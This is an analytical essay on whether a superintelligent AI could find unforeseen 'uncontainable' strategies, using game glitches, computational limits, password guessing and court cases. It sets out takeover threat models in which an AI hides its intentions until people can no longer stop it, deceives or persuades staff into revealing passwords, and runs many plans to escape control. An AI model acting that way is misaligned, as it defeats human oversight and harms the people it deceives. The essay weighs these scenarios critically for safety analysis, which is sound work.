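The examples of lead and the air conditioner come from *Strong uncontainability*, an entry about agents whose strategies we wouldn't recognise as good even if we saw them. Someone in the tenth century who happened to draw the exact plan of an air conditioner would have had no reason to expect it to cool anything. They would first have had to learn how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a motor.

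The entry specifies chemical methods because chemistry can't change one element into another. Physicists can turn lead into gold in a particle accelerator, a few atoms at a time. So when we say that physics forbids something, we have to say which methods we mean.

An agent can change what passes the middle two filters by earning money to buy equipment and running experiments to learn what works. But these are also actions, so each has to pass all four filters, which can be demanding. For the radio in the noughts and crosses example, the program would need circuits that can transmit, a network in range, a way to join it, knowledge of all this, and $20,000.

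People easily misjudge which actions would take too much effort to be worth doing. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes a trick in which the magicians Penn and Teller produced 500 live cockroaches from a top hat on a television host's desk. They spent weeks preparing it, hiring an insect expert who supplied slow-moving cockroaches and building a secret compartment from one of the few materials cockroaches can't cling to. Teller explains that people don't see through such tricks because no sane onlooker would go to so much trouble. An AI system whose labour is cheap could, too, carry out plans that people had dismissed as too much work.

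### Why nobody walks through a rugby player

Games may exaggerate what a clever agent can do, because physics has fewer gaps than game code. Programmers write code that is good enough for ordinary play, and strange things happen when a player leaves the conditions they had in mind. Hemmingsen contrasts this with the flight of a ball, which people can predict very accurately. A rugby player will probably never discover how to walk through an opponent or cross the pitch in a single step.

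This is a good objection to expecting glitches in nature. The parallel universes in *Super Mario 64* exist because the programmers wrote the game's floor search for positions inside the level, and it gives wrong results far outside it. Real space has no such intended range, and it doesn't repeat itself when somebody runs fast enough.

The objection doesn't apply to things people have built. Memory chips and master-keyed locks have an intended range of use, and they have behaved in unintended ways outside it.

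The rugby example also makes physics look more restrictive than it is, because athletes have agreed not to use most of what physics allows. A high jumper with a ladder could clear any bar. The Fosbury Flop gained only a little because the rules had already excluded equipment that would gain a lot. Outside sport, people went from walking to flying by learning more and building things, without finding any flaw in physics. They had been limited mainly by what they knew and could build.

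### Knowledge from outside and attempts that count

Glitch hunters study a game's decompiled code and watch its memory from outside, which Mario cannot do. An AI system in the physical world is in Mario's position. For the comparison with speedrunners to hold, the system would seem to need a view of our universe from outside, which it could get only if our universe were a simulation and the system somehow escaped.

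The learning agents in *Qbert* and hide-and-seek found exploits by playing, without seeing any code, though they could fail a huge number of times and keep trying.

For many targets, an AI system would have the outside view anyway, because the people who made them left descriptions it can read, such as the source code of Linux or the manual for a lock. Nature came with no such description, so physicists have had to work out many of its laws by experiment. An AI system can read their results, but it would have to discover anything further by experiment too.

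The lack of saved states can also be partly overcome. An attacker can usually install a copy of a program, crash it a thousand times and restore it after each crash. Somebody who wants to open a lock can buy the same model to practise on. Practising on a particular bank's staff is much harder, because they can't be copied and they remember earlier attempts.

This affects how we should think about complicated plans. Suppose a plan has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have. The whole plan then works with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Critics of AI takeover scenarios stress this kind of arithmetic, because one impossible step is enough to ruin a plan. Defenders reply that a clever agent would have many plans. With ten independent plans of this quality, the chance that at least one works is

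1 − (1 − 0.33)¹⁰ ≈ 98%.

The second calculation assumes that the agent can try all ten plans, as it could in an emulator. In the real world, the first failure may use up the money or alert the people whom the other plans depended on deceiving. If one failure rules out the other nine plans, the agent's chance goes back to 33%.

### What an agent can calculate

An agent could know every relevant law of physics and still be unable to work out how to use them. Electrons in a solid follow a known equation, but each electron affects all the others. If each of 28 electrons can have ten positions along each of three axes, an exact description of the whole group needs 10³ˣ²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

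Physicists therefore use approximations, and better ones take longer. Suppose a rough method takes a minute for 100 electrons, and its running time grows with the cube of their number. A more accurate method takes 100 minutes for the same 100 electrons, and its time grows with the fourth power:

| Electrons | Rough method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
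| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | About 2 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 years | About 19,000 years |

A plan that depends on new materials or new biology may need many such calculations, each using the uncertain result of the one before. An agent that can't calculate the answers has to run experiments, which take time, require equipment and people, and give others a chance to notice.

Better approximations can weaken this argument considerably, because a calculation that is hopeless in general can be easy in the cases that matter. Proteins are also too complicated for an exact calculation, and people once gave that as a reason why even a very intelligent AI couldn't predict their shapes. The AI system AlphaFold later learned to predict the shapes of many proteins from known examples.

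Missing information is harder to get around than slow computation. Suppose an AI system has spent a week chatting with an employee and has one attempt to guess the employee's password. If the password is ten characters long and uses only lower-case letters and digits, there are 36¹⁰ possibilities, or about 3.7 million billion. The system could do much better than chance by guessing a password that follows a common pattern. But if the password is the name of a childhood cat that the employee never mentioned, the system can't work it out from the conversation, however long it thinks.

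A defender of the inference would reply that the system doesn't have to guess. It could look for a bug in the login program or talk the employee into revealing the password. A proof that something is impossible covers only the methods in its model. For example, Dullien's theorem about the password server covers one flipped digit but not two.

That reply is right, but showing that a model leaves things out doesn't show that any of them would help. The login program may have no useful bug, and the employee may hang up. Experience suggests that ordinary software probably does have such a bug, but we have no comparable experience with plans that require an unknown kind of physics.

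Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences soon have large effects, also limit prediction. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* uses pinball as an example. A reader accepted this limit but replied that an expert player doesn't need to predict where the ball will go after many bounces, because the player keeps it in parts of the machine where the flippers can still control it. An agent can often do the same in the world by avoiding situations it can't predict, but it needs frequent opportunities to correct its course. An agent that has to act once, in secret, wouldn't have them.

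### Laws as part of the mechanics

An agent can break statutes and customs because they are agreed rules, but breaking them has consequences. In August 2024, a chess player in the Russian republic of Dagestan allegedly tried one of Yudkowsky's moves in physical chess. TarjeiJS, in *Chess Player Suspended After Allegedly Poisoning Her Rival*, reports that she smeared mercury from a thermometer at the board where her rival was about to play. She had reportedly asked beforehand whether the security cameras were working and been told they weren't.

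After the accused player's rival felt sick and dizzy, the arbiter checked the camera footage and called the police. The organisers expelled the accused player after the fourth round, and the Russian Chess Federation suspended her. She faced up to three years in jail. Her rival recovered and finished second.

Neither the laws of physics nor the legal code prevented someone from putting mercury on the board. But the cameras, the arbiter and the police were also part of the environment, and they affected what happened next. In this sense, enforcement is one of the world's mechanics. An agent that considered the chemistry of mercury but ignored how people would probably react would have a poor model of the situation.

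This mechanic works less consistently than those in a chess program, because someone has to notice the act, judge it a violation, and respond. Two cryptocurrency cases from 2026 show how uncertain that judgment can be.

In the first, two brothers had exploited a flaw in software used by most Ethereum validators, which check transactions before the network records them. In April 2023 they lured other traders' automated programs into a trap and made about $25 million in 12 seconds. Prosecutors charged them with wire fraud, and a jury couldn't agree on a verdict. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them in November 2026 because the prosecution hadn't shown that they made any material misrepresentation. The market also had no rules against what they did.

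Clarke accepted that the scheme may have "frustrated the spirit" of the software's design (Protos, 2026, *Judge acquits 'MEV brothers' over $25M Ethereum exploit*). In this report's terms, the brothers may have broken an intended rule, but the court didn't find that they had broken the agreed rule in the fraud statute. Clarke added that the ruling didn't decide whether their conduct was moral or violated another law.

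In the second case, however, a jury in the same city took about two hours to convict a man of fraud and money laundering for taking more than $53 million from a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. He had argued that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code, as Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* reported in July. The charges and the facts differed, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other, but nobody could have predicted either of them by reading only the code.

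In the first case, the brothers needed 12 seconds, while the courts took three and a half years. The threat of punishment can influence an agent that has something to lose later, but it does little against one that will have everything it wants before anybody responds. Protection against such an agent has to come from measures that work in advance or immediately, such as limits on what a single account can transfer.

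If an AI system isn't bound by the conventions of a contest, neither are its opponents, who can disconnect its computers, cut the power or do worse. titotal remarks that it is hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm at 800 km/h". People who infer that a world without a rulebook offers every possible action usually assume that only one side can ignore the rules, which makes that side look stronger than it is.

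Defenders reply that people can use these options only if they realise that a contest has started. An intelligent system that meant to act against them would hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it. Whether it could do so depends on how well people monitor it and how many suspicious preparations it needs. The limits on calculation matter again here, because an agent that needs many experiments would find it harder to hide its intentions than one that can work everything out in advance.

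### Testing the claim about unknown moves

If a critic shows that a particular plan would fail, a defender of the inference can always reply that a more intelligent agent would find one that works. Because no number of failed plans can refute the claim that there may always be an unknown move, the claim is of little use for deciding what to do.

Supporters have proposed a more definite version, which is that we should assume any superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people) has at least a one-in-three probability of being cognitively uncontainable. They make exceptions only for systems with extremely limited options, such as one that can only tell us whether a mathematical statement follows from the standard axioms of set theory.

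In principle, evidence could count against a particular probability threshold. Suppose each of n independent systems had at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable. The chance that all of them were containable would then be at most (2/3)ⁿ, which is about 1.7% for ten systems. Ten clear cases of containment would therefore be strong evidence that the one-in-three threshold is too high.

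A clear case would be hard to recognise. We don't have ten superintelligences to test, and a system that never surprises its operators may have had no reason to, or may be waiting. One successful move that nobody foresaw would show that a system was uncontainable, but a year without such a move wouldn't show that it was containable. The threshold is also a recommendation about how uncertain we should be, which we can judge only by the reasons for it.

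*Strong uncontainability* gives reasons both for and against expecting actions we can't foresee. Human psychology is complicated, and people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. People in the tenth century couldn't have foreseen the methods used in the twentieth, even though human brains were the same. But we know the rules of chemistry very precisely. The entry also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. The puzzle would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, which is weak evidence that some powerful-sounding options don't exist for anyone.

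The comparison with the tenth century is good evidence that unknown options exist, but it covers a thousand years of work by many millions of people, so it is much weaker evidence of how many of those options one agent could find in a month.

A more practical test would use existing AI systems. Before a trial, defenders would list every way they could think of for a system to reach a goal, then count how often it succeeded by a route that wasn't on the list. In *NetHack*, a list of the hero's possible actions would have missed the width of the window. Repeating the trials with different levels of access would show which restrictions make unlisted routes less common.

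The one-in-three threshold can't provide that information, because it assigns the same minimum to a system that can only print text and to one with a bank account and a laboratory. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether, under the best conditions, anyone could reasonably be closer to 20% or to 80% confident of having contained an AI in an isolated computer with very limited outputs.
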